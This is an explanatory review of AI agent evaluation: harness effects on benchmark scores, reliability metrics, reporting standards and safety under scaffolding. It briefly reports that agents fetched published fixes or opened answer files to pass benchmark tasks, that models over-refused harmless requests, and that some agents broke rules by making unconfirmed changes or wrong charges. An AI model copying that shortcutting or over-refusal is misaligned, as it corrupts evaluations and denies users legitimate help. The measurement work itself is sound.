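With the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points across pipelines, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With 50 tasks and no reruns, even the 8-point gap could be due to chance. Success rates calculated from the paper's counts of solved tasks are also slightly lower than the reported rates in four of the six pairings, such as 34% instead of 38% for Goose with MiniMax.

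The cost ratio is also doubtful. With Qwen, Goose's total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn. An agent harness normally resends its instructions and the whole conversation on every turn, and Liu and Han found that the instructions and tool descriptions alone took about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out the repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model and less than 10% more with another.

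### What public leaderboards can show

Crossed experiments are expensive, so some researchers try to separate the two effects in existing leaderboard results. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each agent counts as a test taker:

log-odds of solving a task = ability − difficulty

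ability = model effect + harness effect + pair effect

Bulut fitted this to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified. Models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, harnesses for 38%, and particular model-harness pairs for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a strong model and a strong harness appear only together, the data can't separate their effects, and the split depends largely on the method's starting assumptions.

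Bulut then kept only runs whose model appeared in at least two harnesses and whose harness had at least two models, and repeated the filter until it removed no more runs. In the 35 runs that remained, the model's share was 81%, the harness's 14% and the pair's 5%. These figures are imprecise because they cover only ten models and ten harnesses, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, where far more models appear in several harnesses, gave similar shares of 88%, 8% and 4% over 143 runs.

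Better connections between runs explain only part of the rise in the model's share of the variance from 53% to 81%. The estimated variance between models also tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11, because the remaining models differed more from one another. If it had stayed at 1.66 while the other two parts of the variance took their new values, the model's share would have been 59%.

The pair effect also includes more than the interaction in a crossed experiment. Because most pairs have a single run, it includes rerun variation, as well as data errors and anything the labels don't record, such as a new harness version. Two runs had broken result files, one of which marked every task as unsolved, and leaving them in would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

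Adding tasks to a leaderboard doesn't remove the harness problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. They calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_T + σ_MH²/n_H + σ_e²/(n_T n_H))

Here σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MT² is the interaction between model and task, σ_MH² is the interaction between model and harness, and σ_e² is the remaining variance. The benchmark has n_T tasks and n_H harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leaves σ_MH²/n_H unchanged. If σ_MH² is half of σ_M², a benchmark with one harness cannot exceed a reliability of 1/1.5 = 0.67, even with unlimited tasks. With four harnesses, the ceiling rises to 0.89.

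On the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise these by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. When the same data are used to rank fixed pairs of model and harness, reliability is 0.94 to 0.99, because the interaction between the two is then part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to buy without reliably showing which model is better.

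Each of these benchmarks used only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are rough. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between two harnesses' rankings of the models at 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. They advise adding tasks when differences between tasks are the main source of uncertainty, and otherwise spending the money on whatever limits reliability, such as too few harnesses.

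### Why the shares differ

The position paper on harness disclosure by Zhang and colleagues reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bulut's. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 twice in each of three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

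Decomposing the variance in these scores attributes 3% to the model, 88% to the harness and 9% to the interaction between them. Zhang and colleagues also average each model's variance across harnesses, then divide by the average of each harness's variance across models. This ratio is 7.8, whereas in the medical study it was between 0.18 and 0.64.

The choice of models and harnesses explains much of this contrast. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and three harnesses that ranged from one with no error recovery to one with self-checks and rollback. Bulut's data cover nearly three years of models, with scores from 0.4% to 79.2%.

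The model's share of the variation can depend heavily on which models are included. Suppose we add a third model, C, to the invented table, scoring 20 in harness 1 and 24 in harness 2. The interaction's sum of squares stays at 64 and the harness's rises only from 16 to 24, but the model's rises from 4 to 2,469. Its share goes from 5% to 97%, although A, B and the harnesses haven't changed. The medical study had a smaller shift with real models. On the questions about patient histories, the variance ratio was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only the study's three main models.

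Very small models can depend on the harness far more. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested four models in their own harness, built for models that run on a laptop, and in three others. The models averaged 0.886 in Wang and Huang's harness and 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 in the others. One two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 in their harness and 0.271 in the best of the others. It often did worse in the other harnesses because they let it stop before it had done the work. The comparison may have favoured Wang and Huang's own harness, but larger models are less likely to need software to check whether they have produced a file at all.

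The shares also depend on the tasks, as the medical results show, and safety tests can give different shares again. The number of runs matters too, because noise inflates the interaction. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the models changed order in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. If a rerun flips the results of 10% of the tasks, a plausible figure for SWE-bench, noise would produce an interaction sum of squares of about 10 in a grid like theirs. The observed value is 16, so the changes in order may be mostly chance among three nearly equal models. The harness effect has a sum of squares of 150, which is far too large to be explained this way.

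A variance share therefore describes only one set of models, harnesses and tasks. For most decisions, the point differences between the model-harness pairings under consideration are more useful.

### One common harness, or the best harness for each model

To compare models fairly, some evaluators run every model in one common harness, while others run each model in the harness that suits it best. In the invented table, A trails by 6 points if both models run in harness 1 and leads by 10 if both run in harness 2. With each model in its best harness, A leads by 6, 72 to 66. This is the same comparison that misled the company at the start, but it fairly shows which model can do more if the evaluator has tried both models in both harnesses.

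The argument for running models in a common harness is that only the model varies. A common harness is also cheap, other people can repeat the test, and no model benefits from extra tuning by its developer. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench both have a reference harness that many models have run in. Evidence also suggests that rankings from a common harness carry over to other harnesses when the models differ widely. Bulut estimated the model effect for 25 models without using results from Terminal-Bench's reference harness, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in that harness.

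Critics reply that no harness is neutral. A harness's tool formats and prompts may match those one developer used to train its models, and Liu and Han cite a 2026 result in which models trained on one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Such details can change the ranking of models with similar scores. If Starace's experiment had used ReAct as the common harness, Opus would have looked much weaker on level 2 than it does in the other harnesses.

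Supporters of the best-harness approach also point out that a low score may only mean the evaluator failed to get the model to show what it can do. This matters most when testing a model for dangerous abilities. Starace notes that for this reason METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

A model's best score depends on how much effort went into finding a good harness. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and did less for the others. Choosing the highest of several scores also selects for luck. If a model is equally good in five harnesses and scores vary by 1.5 points between runs, the best of five single runs will be about 1.7 points too high on average. To address both problems, evaluators can give every model the same tuning budget, choose the harness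 on one set of tasks, and report the score on another.

Zhang and colleagues accept either a common harness or a crossed grid, as long as the report describes the harness. The smallest useful grid has two models and two harnesses. One common harness is probably enough to compare models that are far apart, but close competitors are worth testing in a second harness to see whether their order depends on the first. Someone choosing an agent should test the exact pairings of model and harness available, since a model's average over other harnesses is only indirect evidence of how those pairings will perform.

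### What a report has to disclose

The studies above show which details can change a result. A report on an agent should include:

- The harness's name and version, and any defaults the evaluator changed. Wang and colleagues raised ZeroClaw's limit on rounds of tool use from about 11 to 200, because beyond the limit it stops showing the model its tools.
- The limits on time, steps, context and reply length, and how many runs ended at each limit.
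- The tools and the network access. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.
- The reasoning and sampling settings for each model, and how much tuning each one received.
- Where the grader looks for the answer, and how often there was none.
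- The number of runs per pairing, the share of results that flip between reruns, and the results for each question.
- How each harness counts tokens, if the report compares costs.

Zhang and colleagues propose requiring every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card" that discloses details of the harness under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the harness logs), verification and governance (permissions and human approval). For coding agents, Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) provides a more detailed set of 12 dimensions, drawn from the source code of existing harnesses. One is whether the user or the model controls the loop. This affects other dimensions. For example, a model that controls the loop has to find the relevant code itself, so its search method matters more. A list of separate features may therefore not show how they affect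 each other.

Current practice falls well short of this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. An earlier version covered 4,766 papers, and the September 2026 version covers 18,574. Among papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the evaluation date. Yet 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

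The audit also found that papers typically tested models well behind the best available, with a median gap of 10.45 points on an index of model capability. The median gap was only 3.52 points for the 746 papers that stated their evaluation date and tested a model with an index score. The larger figure relies partly on dates that Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate because of poor reporting. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for journals and funders to enforce. The audit doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change with newer models or other settings.

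Official guidance is still being developed. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a first draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. A second publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. In *New Report*, NIST warns that common analyses may mix up different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends explicit statistical models of the same family as Bulut's and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

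In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document that excludes agents because they raise further questions, including how to design the harness and set up the test environment. For those questions, NAAIMES refers evaluators to AI 800-2 and to research on agent reliability.

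## Judging the reliability of agents that act over many steps

An agent that changes a flight booking looks up the customer, reads the fare rules, edits a database and perhaps charges a card. Two runs can end with the same correct booking even though one checked the customer's identity and the other skipped the check, or one made three tool calls and the other forty. If an evaluator records only whether the result was right, these runs get the same score. To judge the agent, the evaluator also has to compare the steps each run took, the resources it used and what else it changed.

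### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve metrics for them, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Consistency is how similar an agent's repeated runs are under the same conditions. For outcomes, the metric is (2p − 1)², described earlier, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each and succeeds 5, 4, 3 and 0 times. The tasks score 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1, so outcome consistency, their average, is 0.60. Using only a few runs makes an agent look steadier than it is. Five runs can't split evenly, so a task with an even chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

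The preprint used a different formula, which gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Under that formula, the agent in the example would have scored 0.50. Outcome consistency figures quoted from the preprint are therefore too low. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, explains the correction.

Two metrics compare the sequences of actions in different runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, and the second compares their order. If one run goes "search, open, search, answer" and another goes "search, search, open, answer", the first metric gives 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second gives 0.5 because turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits. A further metric measures the consistency of time, cost and number of calls as e⁻ᶜ, where c is the standard deviation of these quantities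 divided by their mean. If the standard deviation of an agent's costs is half their mean, it scores 0.61. This metric uses only successful runs, since a run that fails early can use few resources.

Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The alterations are tool failures, changes to data formats and tool interfaces, and reworded instructions. If rewording the instructions lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, prompt robustness is 0.90. Because the ratio compares averages, it can hide losses on some tasks that are offset by gains on others.

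To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues have the agent rate its confidence after each task. Their overall predictability score is the Brier score, calculated as one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish successes from failures, and it would score 0.79. If it reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97.

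For safety, a language model reads the record of each run and lists any broken rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's confirmation. This can catch a skipped identity check even when the caller turns out to be the right person. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on 64% of customer-service tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score was 0.55 (1 − 0.64 × 0.70).

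The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but severe failures. They also accept that some users may not want every kind of consistency. An agent that always takes the same route is easier to audit, but it may handle unexpected obstacles less well.

### Results for 15 models

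The published study covers 15 models, counting GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings:

- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (twice) and GPT-5.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with one harness per benchmark. The temperature was 0 where the model allowed it. The other 24 airline tasks contain errors, and dropping them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% to 71.8%. Its predictability also rose, from 0.56 to 0.78, because wrong answer keys had made the agent look overconfident when it was correct.

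The GAIA harness also needed repairs. The agent could open a file that contained the correct answers, and in many cases it went directly to websites that host them. Every task with an Excel file failed because a software component was missing. Those tasks would get a perfect score for outcome consistency, since a fault in the harness can cause the same failure on every run.

The next table gives results from the tracker's *Provider*, *Agent*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* pages.

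| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
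| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Of the models in the table, GPT-5.5 is the most reliable on τ-bench, but on GAIA it is less consistent than the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each benchmark was run with only one harness, so we can't tell whether GAIA's open-ended tasks or its harness caused this.

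Across all 15 models, agents repeated the same types of action more reliably than they repeated the order of those actions. Rewording the instructions tended to hurt them more than broken tools did. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. They also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

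The τ-bench figures are less precise than the study's design suggests. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but every τ-bench accuracy in the table is a whole number of successes out of 78, which fits three runs of 26 tasks. If so, GPT-5.2's outcome consistency of 0.795 means that six tasks had mixed results. One more or one fewer such task would change the score by 0.03, so small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

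### Same tools, different arguments

A tool call has a name and arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures separately how consistently agents repeat the name and the arguments across runs. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

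Yagubyan compared sequences of tool names using the same edit-based method as the Princeton study, and compared the argument values in two calls using the Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Riasat applied to lists of genes. Agreement averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Llama had the least consistent sequences, at 0.71, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered agreement to 0.79 for sequences and 0.52 for arguments. The wording of the final reply matched in fewer than 5% of cases, so an automated test that expects identical text would nearly always fail.

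Yagubyan then compared agreement with correctness across model-task pairs. Pairs with above-median sequence agreement were correct in 90.2% of runs, and the rest in 61.2%. Argument agreement did not correlate significantly with correctness (r = 0.12, p = 0.31). Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless and that operators can use sequence agreement to spot unreliable agents without knowing the right answers.

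The scoring partly creates the link between tool-call sequences and correctness. A run counted as correct only if it called all the required tools, so leaving one out made the run wrong and also lowered the agreement between sequences. Easy tasks probably raise agreement and correctness as well, since they leave fewer ways to vary or fail. To show that an unusual sequence signals a failure, Yagubyan would have to compare runs of the same model on the same task.

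The result for arguments is also weaker than it appears. The p-value implies about 75 pairs, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.34, a range that includes the 0.32 Yagubyan found for sequences. The average also mixes arguments that matter with ones that don't. Two versions of an email's text may be equally good, but sending it to the wrong person is a serious side effect. An operator would do better to check recipients, dates and amounts separately from free text.

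A stable sequence of tool calls doesn't guarantee a stable decision either. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), agents decided each compliance case several times. A Claude Sonnet model reached the same decision every time on 41 of 50 cases but repeated its tool sequence on only 22. On all 50, it used the same set of tools in each run, so only the order or number of calls varied. GPT-OSS repeated its sequence on 46 cases but its decision on only 43. In three cases, it made the same calls in the same order but reached different decisions.

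### Ten runs with and without a behavioural harness

Extra checks can make an agent more consistent, but they cost money. Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, tested this by having coding agents build the same service ten times with a "behavioural harness" and ten times without. This harness was a set of API specifications, examples and tools that guided the agent and gave it test feedback while it worked, a narrower meaning of "harness" than elsewhere in this text. OpenAI's Codex ran the loop in both conditions.

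The service had to handle product searches, check incoming requests and send only the first product found to a message queue. A run counted as a success only if the finished program passed all 178 tests in a separate suite.

| Model | Behavioural harness | Successful runs | Average tokens | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | 1.08 million | 6 min 51 s | $0.406 |
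| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | 11.33 million | 19 min 53 s | $2.679 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | | | $0.273 |

GPT-6 Sol used about 10.5 times as many tokens with the harness, which Jain had expected to save tokens, and had no more successful runs. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna went from three successful runs to ten with the harness, and a Luna run with it still cost 33% less than a Sol run without it.

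Luna's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the harness had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The ten successes in a row are weaker evidence of reliability, since they don't rule out a failure rate of one in four. GPT-6 Sol had no room to improve on this task, so the experiment can't show whether the harness would help it on harder tasks.

All the runs used the same task, so they measure only how often these agents build this service. Repeating the experiment on twenty different services would be much more informative than another ten runs of this one. It's also unclear which part of the harness helped Luna. The agents without it had the written brief but not the specifications and examples, so Luna may have benefited from the extra information, the test feedback or both. Giving a third group the specifications alone would separate the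 two effects.

### When the harness grows

Companies often add tools to agents that are already in use. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes an unchanged model fail tasks it could do before. They built the benchmark from 802 existing tasks, many of them office work such as handling support cases. In each test series, they added tools, skills or specialist agents in three to six stages, starting with those that the most tasks need. In the series with specialists, a lead agent has no tools of its own and must delegate everything.

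Each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available, and the agent attempts it again at later stages. The task never changes, and in the main test the agent keeps no memory between stages. Backward transfer measures the effect on older tasks:

backward transfer = Σ nᵢ(final accuracyᵢ − first accuracyᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of tasks in group i, and the sum excludes the newest group. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on 20 tasks and rises from 40% to 50% on 10 others, backward transfer is −3.3 percentage points. The measure includes tasks that the agent failed at first, so regression to the mean doesn't bias it.

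The largest losses that Ke and colleagues list are 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. They call this harness-induced forgetting. These figures don't match the paper's opening overview, which gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%.

The 34.7% loss probably involves very few tasks. It comes from Codex on tasks from Agents' Last Exam, where its final pass rate was only 4.2%. With a pass rate that low, the loss is presumably relative, not a drop of 34.7 percentage points. A fall from about 6.4% to 4.2% would fit, which is a difference of one or two tasks out of 63. The loss is also the worst of several results, so chance probably exaggerates it.

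Larger toolsets didn't lower accuracy overall. GPT-5 passed 26.0% of EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks with only the tools each task required and 30.2% with the full catalogue, but it used nearly three times as many tokens with the full catalogue. Extra tools can offer useful alternatives and still cause failures on some older tasks. Adding skills made almost no difference, perhaps because the GPT-5 agents hardly ever used them.

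The records of the specialist-agent runs suggest why the lead agent sometimes failed tasks it had solved before. It had more often stopped calling a specialist that the earlier successful run had used than been distracted by a new one. The early stage was not rerun as a control, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Letting agents learn from experience had mixed effects. One memory system raised the pass rate on the EnterpriseOps-Gym tool tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%, but most methods failed to help on Agents' Last Exam. Two of them improved results on that benchmark's older tasks but worsened results on new ones. An operator who adds tools therefore has to retest both old and new tasks.

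### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The Gemini figures seem to support this conclusion. From 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 points, but overall reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82.

Some of this gap is inevitable because of how the overall score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the score and has little room to rise, since all 15 models already average between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, including one with an accuracy of 17%. Failing a task every time also counts as consistent, so a model can lose points when it starts to solve some tasks some of the time.

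Predictability has a different problem, because it rises with accuracy even when an agent gets no better at predicting its own mistakes. If each model had always reported its average GAIA accuracy as its confidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored 0.75 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 0.82. Their actual scores were 0.71 and 0.78, so the gain of 0.07 is about what higher accuracy alone would produce.

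For someone who relies on an agent, a more useful figure may be the chance that a task it has just completed would succeed again. This is pass^2 divided by accuracy. With accuracy A, outcome consistency C and K runs per task,

pass^2 = A − (1 − C)/4 × K/(K − 1)

The tracker's *Benchmark* page lists outcome consistency on GAIA as 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With five runs per task, the chance that a success repeats rose from about 84% to 93%, so the rate of failing to repeat one fell by more than half. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2 have similar outcome consistency (0.76 and 0.80), but their chances of repeating a success are about 56% and 87%. Measured by the chance of repeating a success, reliability has improved considerably along with accuracy.

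Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee steadier results in every harness. The best evidence is GPT-5.5, which solves more of GAIA than Gemini 2.5 Pro but repeats a success only about 80% of the time. According to Princeton University, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

The Princeton results don't include the GPT-6 models. The limited evidence on these models suggests they are highly consistent on tasks they can do. GPT-6 Sol built Jain's service every time. In the computer-use test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only two of 50 tasks, which implies an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. Neither test used the Princeton tasks or measured robustness or predictability.

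Harder tasks may still expose inconsistency. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites results from CAR-bench, where frontier agents passed all three attempts at a task less than half the time in the hardest category, but passed at least one attempt more often. The low rate of passing all three doesn't by itself show inconsistency, because it also reflects tasks that an agent can never do.

An agent with high enough accuracy must also produce consistent results. If its accuracy is A, its outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)². This minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy but only 0.36 at 80%, which is about the highest average accuracy in the Princeton study. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would also be reliable, but they expect new and harder benchmarks to keep accuracy well below perfect. They also argue that an agent acting without human review must meet a higher standard of reliability.

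## Checking whether safety results carry over from the bare model to the agent

Developers often measure a model's safety by sending it test questions directly and scoring the replies. But people use the model inside a harness, which gives it different instructions, calls it several times per task and may give it tools that can change records or move money. A score from direct prompts is a poor guide to the model's safety in a harness unless the model behaves the same way in both settings.

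### Four safety benchmarks in three harnesses

Gringras, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this with six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the same 2,617 items by direct prompt and in three harnesses. The items come from four benchmarks, and a "safe" answer means something different in each:

- TruthfulQA (817 items): choosing the true option over a common misconception.
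- BBQ (800): answering questions about a short passage without relying on social stereotypes. If the passage doesn't give the answer, the safe option is "unknown".
- A sycophancy test (500): choosing an answer that doesn't simply match the opinions the user has expressed.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together): refusing 125 harmful requests and answering 375 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

The first harness is a ReAct loop with up to five rounds and three simple tools, such as a calculator. In the second, a critic (the same model with another prompt) reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once. The third, map-reduce, splits each question into parts, answers them in separate calls, and combines the results. Only ReAct lets the model choose actions, and there it called a tool in only about a quarter of the logged runs. The study therefore covers common ways of wrapping a model but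 hardly tests agents that take actions.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main tests and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. The study departed from that plan in places, for example by adding Mistral Large 2 and using a simpler regression model. It also dropped 2,696 of the 62,808 answers, mostly because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. That left 60,112 scored answers.

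The table gives the change in the share of safe answers compared with direct prompting, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

With direct prompts, 75.9% of answers were safe. The average drops in safety with ReAct and the critic were small enough to pass the equivalence test. Map-reduce produced one more unsafe answer than direct prompts for every 14 questions.

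The equivalence holds only for this mix of benchmarks. Of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks, four pass the same test. The critic's average change is small because a gain on TruthfulQA offsets a loss on BBQ. Without TruthfulQA, its average loss would be about 3.2 points, outside the margin.

A lower safety score doesn't always mean more harmful answers. With the critic, accuracy on BBQ fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage answers, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions that it doesn't. The critic is prompted to look for bias, so it probably pushed models to answer "unknown" too often, which counts as unsafe when the passage gives the answer.

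### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Suppose a passage mentions that a young man and an old man tried to book a taxi with an app, and the question asks who found the app difficult (an invented example in the style of BBQ). The options are the young man, the old man and "unknown". The passage doesn't say, so "unknown" is correct. Map-reduce handles the question in three steps:

1. The first call reads the whole question and writes sub-questions, such as "Which of the two men is likely to have less experience with apps?"
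2. A separate call, or worker, answers each sub-question without seeing the original question or its options. Nothing tells the worker that "unknown" is an acceptable answer, so it may well name the old man.
3. The last call sees the original question and options again, together with the workers' answers. Those answers now favour the stereotype.

To check that this happens, Gringras logged the text that each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the questions had options when they reached the first call. Only eight of the 423 worker inputs that followed contained any.

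In another test, every worker received the options and an instruction to consider them. Five models each answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions this way. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
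| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%, though the added instruction may have helped too. The remaining loss could have several causes, but longer reasoning is unlikely to be one of them. When the models reasoned step by step with the whole question in view, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

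Some of the loss comes from answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers contained no readable choice and counted as unsafe. Excluding these answers reduces its loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

The 7.3-point figure therefore doesn't apply to a company that uses map-reduce on open requests, which have no answer options to lose. Map-reduce raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench, which are closer to that case. But three quarters of those items are harmless requests, so a model can score higher just by refusing less. GPT-5.2 improved, refusing 37.1% of the harmless requests instead of 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of the harmful ones, down from 94.4%.

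The wording of a harness's internal prompts can affect scores more than the number of calls does. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in how strictly they told the model to review its answer. With the mildest wording, BBQ scores moved by less than 4 points. A strict instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ scores for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. A strict instruction to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score.

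### The same question in two formats

Making a multiple-choice question open-ended by removing its answer options can by itself change a safety score. In a separate exploratory experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both formats. The table shows the share of safe answers, or of correct answers for the two knowledge tests, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Gap (points) |
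|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety questions, the open format raised scores by about 5 to 20 points. It also changed the models' ranking. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% with open answers.

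The gap may come from the scoring, because the two formats had different graders. Software extracted the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer and compared it with the key. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged the open answers, with separate instructions for each benchmark. If it passes answers that would fail against the key, open-answer scores will be higher even when the tested model's behaviour is the same.

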